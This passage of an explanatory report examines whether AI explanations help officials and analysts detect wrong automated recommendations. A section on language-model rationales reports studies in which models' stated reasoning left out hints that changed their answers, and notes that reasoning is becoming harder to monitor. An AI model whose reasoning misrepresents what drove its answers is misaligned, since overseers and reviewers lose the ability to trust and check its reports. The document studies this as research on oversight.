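In most of these experiments, the explanation was already on the screen. At work, people may have to choose to open it, and they may have reasons not to. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes two experiments that Alex Chan, an economist at the school, ran on this choice.

In the first, participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They decided how to divide a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option.

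Some participants earned a larger bonus if the borrowers repaid. This gave them a financial reason to favour the borrower with the low risk score, although their bonus did not depend on following the AI. They were more likely to look at the scores, and more likely to avoid the explanations, than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment. They avoided explanations most when they knew that an explanation might involve race or gender. In a version that drew attention to checking for unfairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to skip the explanation. This gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

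The participants with a bonus seem to have avoided learning that the score which served their interests might rest on discrimination. Officials don't usually earn a bonus for each overpayment they find, but their office may set targets for savings or for the number of claims cleared. Such targets give officials a reason not to open an explanation that could cast doubt on a convenient flag. An audit that records only whether explanations were available wouldn't show whether officials avoided opening them.

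People also undervalue explanations when they have no such motive. In Chan's second experiment, an AI had labelled a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants now had good reason to distrust the label if it was based on the gap. Instead, the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%.

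A caseworker is often in the same position. She may know from a letter that a claimant's hours have changed, and so feel no need to find out why the model flagged the claim. But if the flag was based on the old hours, she could tell from the letter and the explanation together that it was out of date. People in the experiment offered more for the explanation only after Chan had taken them through this reasoning step by step, and they then offered 23.7% more.

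## What happens when civil servants are given explanations?

Most of the experiments described so far tested online workers, consumers or students. Officials may respond differently because they know their subject better, have a file to consult and make decisions that affect real people. There is little evidence about how they respond. The experiment that most resembled work in a benefits office mainly used students, while studies of serving officials measured trust or tested scores without explanations.

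### Visible rules in immigration cases

The Dutch immigration service has automated some of its decision-making since 2010. Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, built an experiment from the service's published rules. Participants granted or refused 30 applications for asylum or a residence permit, with the relevant law in front of them. The researchers chose only cases with an uncontested outcome, so that each had a correct answer.

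In one condition, participants worked unaided. In another, they saw a suggested decision and could look up the rules and input data behind it. In the third, they saw a machine-learning model's suggestion with a confidence score, but no reasons. Half of the suggestions from each tool were wrong, because of false input data, rules that left out exceptions, or faulty training examples.

The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

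| | Unaided | Machine learning | Visible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced participants | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Experienced participants | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All participants | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Janssen and colleagues conclude that people found more errors when they could see the rules. They infer this from the total number of correct decisions, which does not show how many of the 15 wrong suggestions people caught. Participants who could see the rules made 4.2 mistakes on average. They caught 10.8 of the wrong suggestions (72%) if every mistake was accepting a wrong suggestion, and all 15 if every mistake was rejecting a right one. The same calculation for machine learning gives a range of 64% to 100%. Because the two ranges overlap, people may have caught more errors with either the visible rules or machine learning.

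It is also odd that the suggestions helped at all, because a suggestion that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss. The certainty figures may have contained some useful information. Seeing the rules and data together may also have helped people apply the law. If so, an official might benefit just as much from a screen that showed the relevant rules without a suggestion, but the experiment did not test this.

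The two tools differed in more than their explanations. Only the rules were shown with the input data, where participants could spot a false entry directly, and the tools made different kinds of mistakes. The published significance test covers all three conditions at once. A rough calculation from the published variances suggests that the difference between the rules and machine learning was only just significant (p ≈ 0.03), assuming that different people took part in each condition, which is unclear from the paper.

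Most participants were students on master's courses that prepare people for government work, because the researchers could not recruit enough decision-makers at the immigration service. A few civil servants from another large organisation took part, but too few for a statistical comparison. The "experienced" participants, mainly international students, had applied for a Dutch permit themselves. Even this limited familiarity increased the number of correct decisions by 3.3, more than either tool did. Experienced people working unaided did better than inexperienced people who could see the rules.

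### Advice that matches what officials already think

Automation bias means deferring to an automated system despite evidence against it, or without looking for any. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person it concerns. Automation bias could lead an official to miss any sort of error, while selective adherence might lead her to catch errors that harm people she is inclined to believe and miss the same errors when they harm others.

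Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants for both. The participants played members of a school board and chose which of three new teachers should lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. The researchers told all participants that the score was 95% accurate, but told some that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score always had the best written assessment.

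Only 4.8% of the civil servants who thought the score came from an algorithm followed it when choosing which teacher to dismiss, compared with 8.6% of those who thought it came from consultants. Most dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no automation bias, which they define as deferring more to an algorithm than to a human expert given the same contrary evidence.

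The result is encouraging, but the task made it easy to disagree with the score because the written assessment was in the same table. In the woman's benefit claim, by contrast, the evidence against the score is a payslip that the official must think to request. The researchers also did not establish which teacher was the weakest, so the study measures reliance on a score rather than detection of errors.

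To test for selective adherence, some participants were shown a Moroccan surname for the lowest-scoring teacher and others a typical Dutch one. In an earlier round with 792 Dutch citizens, 12.3% followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6% against the teacher with the Dutch name, a difference that was significant only on a one-sided test. Among civil servants the pattern was reversed, as 5.0% followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3% against the teacher with the Dutch name.

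The civil servants answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used a model with nationality as a feature, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud, most of them with dual nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and warier of algorithms. Participants may also have given the answer they thought respectable, because a panel with links to the government had invited them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also cite less reassuring evidence from real decisions, a 2018 study by Stevenson which found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant.

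In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) included explanations in an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three reports, about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, giving 294 responses in all. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places to block.

The researchers had asked other officers which place they would expect. After a cash-machine robbery, it was the one near the motorway. The system recommended either the expected place or the other one, with or without a short explanation, such as that robbers often flee by motorway. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. These are the averages:

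| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation against officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Recommendation in line with officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Trust rose by about 0.38 points when the system's output agreed with the officers' own judgement (p = 0.003). Explanations made no significant difference to trust, but they may have had a small effect, since the confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.40.

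This experiment can't show whether explanations help officers find errors, because the robbers were imaginary and nobody had established which way they fled. An officer who rejected an unexpected recommendation may have been correcting the system or ignoring good advice. Officers who trusted the recommendation more were more likely to follow it, but this doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

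The explanations were also weak. The researchers wrote them, and the explanation for the expected place told officers something most of them already believed. An explanation that revealed an unfamiliar fact might have had more influence. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers who rely on their own judgement may resist faulty advice, but that a sound system will have trouble correcting the officers' mistakes.

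### Wrong scores in a working system

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault produced wrong scores in real child-protection cases. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. Since August 2016, the worker has seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from the family's administrative records. For some time the software passed wrong values to the model, often zeros instead of the recorded values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

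Workers often acted as if they knew the correct score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they opened an investigation in almost 60% of those where the score was too low and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others. The workers had evidently learned something about these families that the displayed score did not reflect.

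They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they investigated these calls about as often as calls with an accurate score. The software labelled some of the highest-scoring calls as mandatory investigations. Workers investigated 66% of the calls with this label, and 57% of those that had it only because of incorrect data. Some of these families may still have needed an investigation, since even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction. But a wrong flag on a benefit claim is also an overestimate of risk, the type of error these workers caught less reliably.

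Judges in Maryland seem to have shown the opposite tendency. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise another study, in which human errors had made some sentencing recommendations wrong. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences. Officials may catch different errors depending on which mistake they most fear making, though neither study tested this.

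The hotline software displayed a score without any explanation, and workers still resisted wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have helped or hindered them. A list of the feature values might have exposed the fault, because workers could have noticed the false zeros, but they might also have trusted the list and spent less time on the original records.

### Explanations on a realistic caseload

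One of the most realistic tests of explanations involved fraud review at an online retailer, so the participants were private-sector analysts rather than officials. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) worked with three analysts who reviewed purchases that were hard for the retailer's model to classify. The analysts could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

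They reviewed 500 past purchases in each of seven conditions, in a fixed order. First they saw only the details of the purchase, then also the model's score, and then the score with an explanation. The explanation listed the six features with the largest shares, as calculated by LIME or one of two methods designed for decision trees, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Two sham explanations listed random or plainly irrelevant features. The times in the table include ten extra minutes for every purchase that went to a senior colleague.

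| | Average time per purchase | Correct decisions | Share of fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% |

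The score made analysts faster and more accurate. The real explanations, taken together, slowed them down again without significantly improving any measure of their decisions. Analysts caught smaller shares of the fraud when they had explanations. These differences were not statistically significant, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could easily have missed a real fall of ten percentage points.

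Analysts nonetheless felt surer when they had a real explanation. They were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they had the score alone. They rated the sham explanations poorly, so they could tell them from real ones, but they made about equally good decisions with either kind.

Explanations had appeared to help the same analysts in an earlier experiment, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) by Jesus, Belém and colleagues. The analysts became much less accurate when they saw the score, and explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. But half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of those the analysts normally review, and the analysts could not refer difficult cases to anyone. When Amarasinghe and colleagues corrected both weaknesses, the benefit disappeared. The Dutch immigration experiment has similar weaknesses,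 since half of its suggestions were wrong and participants had to grant or refuse every application.

Even with the normal rate of fraud, an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also calculated

regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

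A missed fraud counted as a loss of three times the value of the purchase, and a blocked honest purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value. Regret, which measures these losses, was 8.9% with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the real explanations, but these differences were not significant. LIME had the highest accuracy of all the conditions and also the highest regret.

A benefits office would need different weights from a retailer's, because wrongly stopping someone's income may do far more harm than missing an overpayment of the same size. An office that adopted a retailer's weights could choose an explanation that led officials to cut too many correct payments.

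### Time for each case

Reading an explanation takes time that an official could spend on the file. Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sibyl*, observed child-protection screeners in a Colorado county, where teams spend five to ten minutes on each case. They spend most of that time reading and reviewing the details, which leaves one or two minutes for discussion. The county was introducing a risk model with 461 features, and no team could review more than a handful in the time available.

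After trying several displays with the screeners, Zytek and colleagues recommended a feature attribution, which shows how much each factor pushes a score up or down. This suits the way screeners work, because they already spend much of their time weighing facts that raise the risk to a child against facts that lower it. The formal tests, with 13 experts and 12 other people, show which display screeners found most useful, but not whether it helped them reject more wrong scores.

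The fraud analysts used the same explanations differently. One stopped reading them when they made no sense, and became faster. Another checked every explanation against the data, but the researchers suspect analysts might not do this with live purchases. If so, an experiment may show more careful checking than an office will get when staff have a queue to clear.

Participants in the immigration experiment spent 20 to 75 minutes on 30 cases, or 40 seconds to two and a half minutes per case. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that productivity targets can make it sensible for an official to accept a system's output. If an agency adds an explanation without giving officials time to read it, they could skip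 it or read it instead of the file.

### Access to the file

Hotline workers in Allegheny County could correct wrong scores partly because they had information from the call and direct access to the administrative records, which still contained the correct history when the model received zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who have always had a score would do as well.

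Access to the records helped because the fault arose between the database and the model. In the woman's claim, the database itself is wrong, so checking an explanation against it would only reassure the official.

The fraud analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against other data, and one suggested putting all the important information in a single window to avoid scrolling. A benefits office could make checking easier by showing where each figure in an explanation came from and when the office received it. An official who saw that the income figure came from one payroll entry would know to verify that entry.

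### Authority to override

In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave a "mandatory" call uninvestigated. They still left about a third of these calls uninvestigated, but the rule added work only when they wanted to do less than the software recommended. If a benefits office required written reasons for clearing a flagged claim but not for upholding it, officials would have a similar incentive to uphold wrong flags.

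Staffing also limits what an official can do. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the score, probably because it investigates as many as its resources allow. An official who follows a score that is too high can therefore use up investigation time that another family needed.

Officials may need a way to act on doubts without making a final decision. The fraud analysts could refer a purchase to a senior colleague, who would typically do more research or contact the customer. They referred 5.9% of purchases when they had only the purchase details, and 2.2% when they also had the score. Adding explanations did not significantly change that rate, even though analysts felt more confident with them. Participants in the immigration experiment had no such option, and some disliked this so much that they gave up.

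Spatola points out that a formal right to override is not enough if officials cannot use it in practice. To find obstacles that do not appear in the written policy, an agency could compare how long it takes to uphold a flag with how long it takes to clear one, and count how often supervisors refuse requests to clear flags.

### Feedback on past decisions

Child-protection screeners can learn what an investigation found if they open one, but if they don't, the agency records the call and normally hears no more unless someone reports the family again. In 2018, American agencies investigated 56% of the 4.3 million reports they received and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of the investigated cases, according to figures that Zytek and colleagues cite. Screeners had little chance to learn which of their decisions not to investigate the other 44% were wrong.

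A benefits official who clears a flagged claim won't find out whether she was right if nobody looks at it again. The office could have a colleague fully check a random sample of the claims she cleared and those where she upheld the flag, and tell her the results. She would learn about both kinds of mistake, and the office could calculate how often she detects errors.

The fraud analysts normally receive regular feedback, including specific purchases they misjudged, but they received none during the experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts might learn to use explanations better over time, and propose a trial that starts with training and a performance review. The analysts wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been for past purchases.

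Long experience with a system can also make people less careful. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, as well as Selten and colleagues, point out that the evidence for automation bias comes largely from fields such as aviation, where people have long used reliable automated systems. Participants in their studies used an unfamiliar system for a single session. Officials who have seen a model be right for months may defer to it more than those participants did.

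Spatola reports that, in experiments on AI assistance, systems that gave people direct answers led them to rely on the system more over time and then miss even obvious errors when it went wrong. The article gives no figures, but it recommends that agencies test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated use. A benefits office could do this by occasionally including old claims whose scores are known to be wrong in officials' normal work, as long as the resulting decisions never reached a claimant.

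## Do written reasons from language models help reviewers?

Officials who know little statistics may struggle to use a list of feature shares, and a language model can replace the list with prose. For the woman in the shop, it might write: "This claim needs review. The declared income is well below the employer's figure and the claimant has recently moved, which together suggest unstable circumstances." This explanation is easy to follow and sounds like an experienced colleague. In the used-car experiment, people who read such reasons followed correct advice more often, but they did not clearly catch more of the wrong advice.

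### Reasons that fit the answer

A language model is a neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. If an office asks it to assess a claim and give reasons, it produces the word "refer" and then the reasons in the same way. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues therefore treat such reasons as plausible stories that fit the output, rather than as an account of how the model produced it.

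A feature attribution comes from a calculation about the model that anyone with access can repeat, although the result can mislead. The way a language model writes does not ensure that its stated reasons match whatever produced the answer. If it gives "unstable circumstances" as a reason for referring someone, the phrase may describe something that affected the output, or it may be wording that often follows a decision to refer.

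The order in which a model writes its answer and explanation also matters. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-4o to predict whether a student would pass a course. They told it to give its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer. Newer "reasoning models" write out their working before they answer. That working can affect the answer, but it can also leave out something that affected the answer more.

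Some systems use a language model only to turn another model's feature attribution into prose. An official can then rely on the prose only if the attribution correctly describes the scoring model and the prose matches the attribution. The official can easily check whether the prose matches by comparing it with the attribution's numbers.

### Testing whether the stated reasons were the real ones

Researchers can test stated reasons by adding a cue that could sway a model's answer and checking whether its reasons mention the cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave two early models multiple-choice questions with worked examples. In one test, they reordered the options so that the right answer in every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written arguments for it did not mention the pattern.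 Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Its researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reader can't take length as a sign of faithfulness.

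Both models are well over a year old, but the problem persists in newer ones. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor.

An agency that buys a language model usually can't inspect its internal numbers, but it can vary the input. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, propose two measures for each factor that a rationale names:

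necessity = share of tests in which changing the factor changes the output

sufficiency = share of tests in which keeping the factor preserves the output

The simple two-feature model from earlier shows why an agency needs to test whether a stated reason is necessary and whether it is sufficient. The model flags a claim only if there is an income mismatch and a recent move. Removing the mismatch from the woman's claim always removes the flag, so the mismatch is necessary. Keeping the mismatch but removing the move also removes the flag, so the mismatch is not sufficient. The rationale "flagged because of the income mismatch" would therefore pass only the necessity test. A language model's output can change from one run to the next, so the tester would need many runs.

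Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, tested the method on two invented tasks, recommending advisers to clients and judging whether prompts were harmful. They intend it as a check on explanations that staff use to monitor a system or decide when to escalate a case. The method would suit the agency's testers better than its caseworkers, who have no time to rerun each claim. It also can't show whether the input data are correct.

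### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

An unfaithful rationale could still help a reviewer, for example by reminding her of a document she should open. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) sensibly defines a rationale as useful if a person who had the wrong answer corrects it after reading the rationale. To find a model's errors, reviewers need rationales that are useful in this sense when the model is wrong.

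The most realistic test took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Lane and colleagues asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to judge 48 proposals for its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Screeners used a standard list of criteria to decide whether each proposal was good enough to advance. This work resembles a first check of grant applications, although the screeners were not civil servants.

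The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the proposal, or a recommendation with written reasons.

In the early version of the paper, screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than screeners without it. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on a criterion about measurable facts, giving reasons did not change how often screeners followed the recommendation. When the criterion was a matter of opinion, and screeners had less to check the reasons against, they followed the recommendation 12 points more often if it came with reasons.

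Screeners who clicked more on a recommendation to fail a proposal on factual grounds were more likely to override it, especially when it came with written reasons. This is a hopeful sign, because a reason about a fact may give a sceptical screener something to look up. But some screeners may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

The later versions contain more evidence on the quality of the decisions. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, particularly a recommendation to reject. They also made better decisions than screeners working alone, whether or not the AI gave reasons. Adding reasons made screeners more likely to follow the recommendation but did not improve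 their decisions further.

An apparently newer version is less favourable to written reasons. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that bare recommendations improved decisions, but recommendations with reasons did not. Screeners who read reasons were particularly likely to follow advice to reject, some of which was wrong. They turned down substantially more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to screeners accepting persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

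The two accounts differ on whether reviewers do better with AI recommendations and reasons than with no AI, but in both, adding reasons did not improve on the recommendation alone. The benchmark is also less definitive than a payslip, because a rejection counts as "wrong" if the panel disagreed with it, and nobody knows which of the 48 projects would have succeeded.

MIT Solve, which ran the competition, still has a strong reason to use such tools. Its *generative ai for philanthropic workflows whitepaper* puts the manual work for its 2,900 applications in 2025 at more than 190 hours, and reports that its AI tool halved screening time without lowering quality. It also warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas with high potential. A benefits office also handles unconventional cases, such as a claimant with four employers, and a fluent paragraph about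 "inconsistent earnings" could likewise lead a reviewer to dismiss her claim.

### Does plainer wording help?

Marusich and colleagues tested whether an agency could avoid these effects by asking the language model for neutral wording. The study had 320 online participants, none recruited as officials. Several of the researchers had also worked on the earlier experiment in which rules did not help people predict reoffending or income.

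Participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult had a high income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of cases. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage skimming. After each case, participants learned whether they had been right, feedback that officials often do not get.

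The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). They made people follow the prediction more often, but only the neutral version had a clearly significant effect compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The researchers had expected reliance to keep rising with persuasiveness, but it tapered off with the extreme version, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Asking for a neutral tone would therefore be a poor safeguard.

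Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. About 30% of participants who saw only GPT-4o's prediction or a neutral explanation did better than GPT-4o, compared with 23% of those who read a persuasive explanation, but this difference was not significant.

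### Readers who know the subject

Expertise may protect people from bad explanations. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care doctors and lay people judged images of skin conditions. Written reasons raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with reasons and by 14.6% with the answer alone. The reasons often made them more confident in a wrong answer.

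The doctors resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Even so, written reasons did not make them more accurate than the prediction alone did. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with reasons and 25.8% without, a difference that was not significant. However, their confidence matched their accuracy better when they were given reasons. This could be useful in an office where staff can pass doubtful cases to a colleague, because they would have a better idea of which cases to pass on.

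At MIT Solve, by contrast, the reasons influenced both experts and community screeners. Part of the difference may be due to how Lane and colleagues defined experts. They included the organisation's employees, financial sponsors and reviewers, who did not necessarily know much about the health problem a proposal addressed. A doctor looking at a rash can compare the rationale with what she sees. An experienced benefits official can likewise check a rationale against a familiar rule on earnings, but she may be closer to a lay reader when a claim involves a foreign pension.

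### Fluent prose about false data

A faithful rationale can still hide an error. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness* with a model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. The judges were the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, not people, so the results can only suggest how an official might respond.

The forecasting model relied mainly on consumption in the previous seven weeks. For each forecast, software calculated SHAP values, and a language model turned them into a short explanation. The researchers then corrupted the data, making past consumption too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season, and repeated the whole process. The new explanations correctly described the new SHAP values, but the forecasts were based on false consumption figures.

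The judges always saw the data, the SHAP values and figures on the model's past accuracy, and had to decide whether each forecast was reliable. The table shows how often they were right.

| | Without prose | With prose |
|---|---|---|
| Sound data, judged reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted data, judged unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Reviewers detected corrupted data half as often when they had the written explanations. The explanations presented the corrupted figures as sensible, even though language models have plenty of general knowledge about heating and winter and might have been expected to flag the figures as odd.

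Overall accuracy could hide this loss, as in the earlier example of 100 outputs. If only 5 of every 100 forecasts used corrupted data, the judges would make about 92 correct decisions without the prose and 94 with it.

In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues sometimes replaced the explanation with one written for a different week. Judges correctly estimated the size of the forecasting error 45.0% of the time with no prose, 47.9% with the correct explanation and 45.8% with the wrong one, differences that chance could easily explain. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81 with no prose, 3.95 with the correct explanation and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raised confidence. That is plausible, but both increases are small, and the one with the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

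They recommend a separate warning when the input looks unusual, shown before the written explanation so that fluent wording can't make the input seem normal. This would help with the corrupted electricity data, which were far outside the normal range for the season, but not with an ordinary-looking error such as the one in the woman's income record.

### Food assistance in the United States

While these questions remain open, American states are increasingly using AI to manage benefit programmes and reduce caseloads, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), which also reports that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. A mistake about eligibility could leave people without benefits they depend on.

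States are hurrying to adopt AI partly because stricter federal rules penalise them financially if they make too many payment errors in SNAP, the food-assistance programme. The radio programme Marketplace reported that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications for possible mistakes before paying benefits. Garcia reported in *Florida may hire an AI vendor to help decide which hungry families* that Republican leaders in Florida's legislature had set aside $4 million for a SNAP contract, pending a final vote.

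ArcaMax reports that in New York City, AI helps identify mismatches in calculations before staff process a case, though the mayor has listed the contract as unnecessary spending. These mismatches are comparatively easy to check. If the software shows that the application gives one rent and the calculation uses another, the caseworker can look at both figures and correct the wrong one without needing an explanation of how the software found them.

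A language model could add a written explanation to the same alert, such as "the household's reported expenses appear inconsistent with its circumstances". This would help the caseworker less than the two rents, and the experiments above suggest that it would make her more likely to agree with whatever the software recommends. If the software recommends refusal, the household risks being wrongly refused. A penalty for payment errors gives a state good reason to look for payments it should not make, but a wrongly refused family receives no payment, so its case may not appear in a count of wrong payments.

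Before buying a system, a state could test whether written reasons help caseworkers catch its errors. The test would use fully checked applications and include wrong recommendations both to pay and to refuse. Some caseworkers would see only the recommendations, some would see reasons and some would see the conflicting documents. The state should count wrong payments and wrong refusals separately, because the MIT Solve results suggest that reasons may reduce one while increasing the other.

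### Links to the law and the file

Language models can also answer officials' questions about the rules. Suppose the official asks how to treat the woman's new hours. The model answers that the office should average the woman's last three months' earnings, because averaging is fair to people whose income varies. That reason is sensible, but it gives the official nothing to check the answer against. A link to the relevant paragraph of the rules would show her that, in this invented scheme, averaging does not apply after a permanent change of hours. She could then reject the answer without knowing anything about the model.

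The model generates both the answer and the rationale, so the same mistake can appear in both. The rule came from the legislature and the payslip from the employer, so both are independent of the model.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers, again not officials, to judge whether factual claims were true. People who read a language model's explanation worked faster than people who read passages from a search engine, and were about as accurate overall. But they relied too much on wrong explanations. When the model argued both for and against a claim, this over-reliance fell, but people did not do significantly better than with the passages. Showing the explanation and the passages together was no better than showing the passages alone.

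Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of sources more directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where 308 participants answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The latter result suggests that some people read explanations critically when there is a visible flaw.

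These results favour links, but factual questions are easier to settle than most questions of benefit law. A passage can state a general rule while the relevant exception appears three pages later. The model can also link to a real paragraph that does not support its answer, or to a version that is no longer in force. An official who sees a reference may assume it supports the answer and never open it, as many of the loan officers in Chan's experiment left explanations unopened.

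An agency can make answers easier to check by showing the relevant source sentence beside each one, with the date of the version and a link to the full text. Ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, but a person still has to judge whether they apply to the claim. As with the highlighted maze routes, making the check easier matters because an official with five minutes per claim is more likely to read one sentence than to search a 40-page regulation.

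Which document a written reason links to matters as much as having the link. In the woman's claim, a reviewer who followed a link to the payroll record would only see the false income again, but the payslip would show that it was wrong.

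## What has found the errors in government systems?

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, also stopped paying Child Benefit to thousands of families because of false records like the payroll entry behind the woman's score. HMRC pays the benefit to about 6.9 million families, and most claimants must live in the UK to qualify. In August 2025 it began using airline data to look for parents who had moved abroad, and by October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It later found that 59% of them were eligible or had payroll records showing that they still worked in the UK.

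### Airline records and Child Benefit

This was data matching, not machine learning. The Home Office compared a list of claimants with airline passenger information and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more. The case shows that wrong input data can cause errors even without a model.

According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the airline data recorded who intended to travel, so a family that cancelled a holiday could appear to have left. The data also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry could appear to still be abroad. The same thing happened to people who flew from Northern Ireland and came home across the land border.

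HMRC knew that the travel data could not prove where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked each person up in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, and dropped those who still had a job in the UK. This removed 13% of the matches they investigated. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. The travel data for the rollout also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, it opened some enquiries about children who had not been born when the parent was supposedly abroad.

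Claimants exposed the problem by telephoning HMRC. HMRC handled calls equal to 4% of its open enquiries in the week of 15 September and 13% two weeks later. Journalists and MPs took up the cases from mid-October. HMRC's main performance measures counted ineligible claims and money saved, neither of which would reveal that eligible families had lost their payments. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise.

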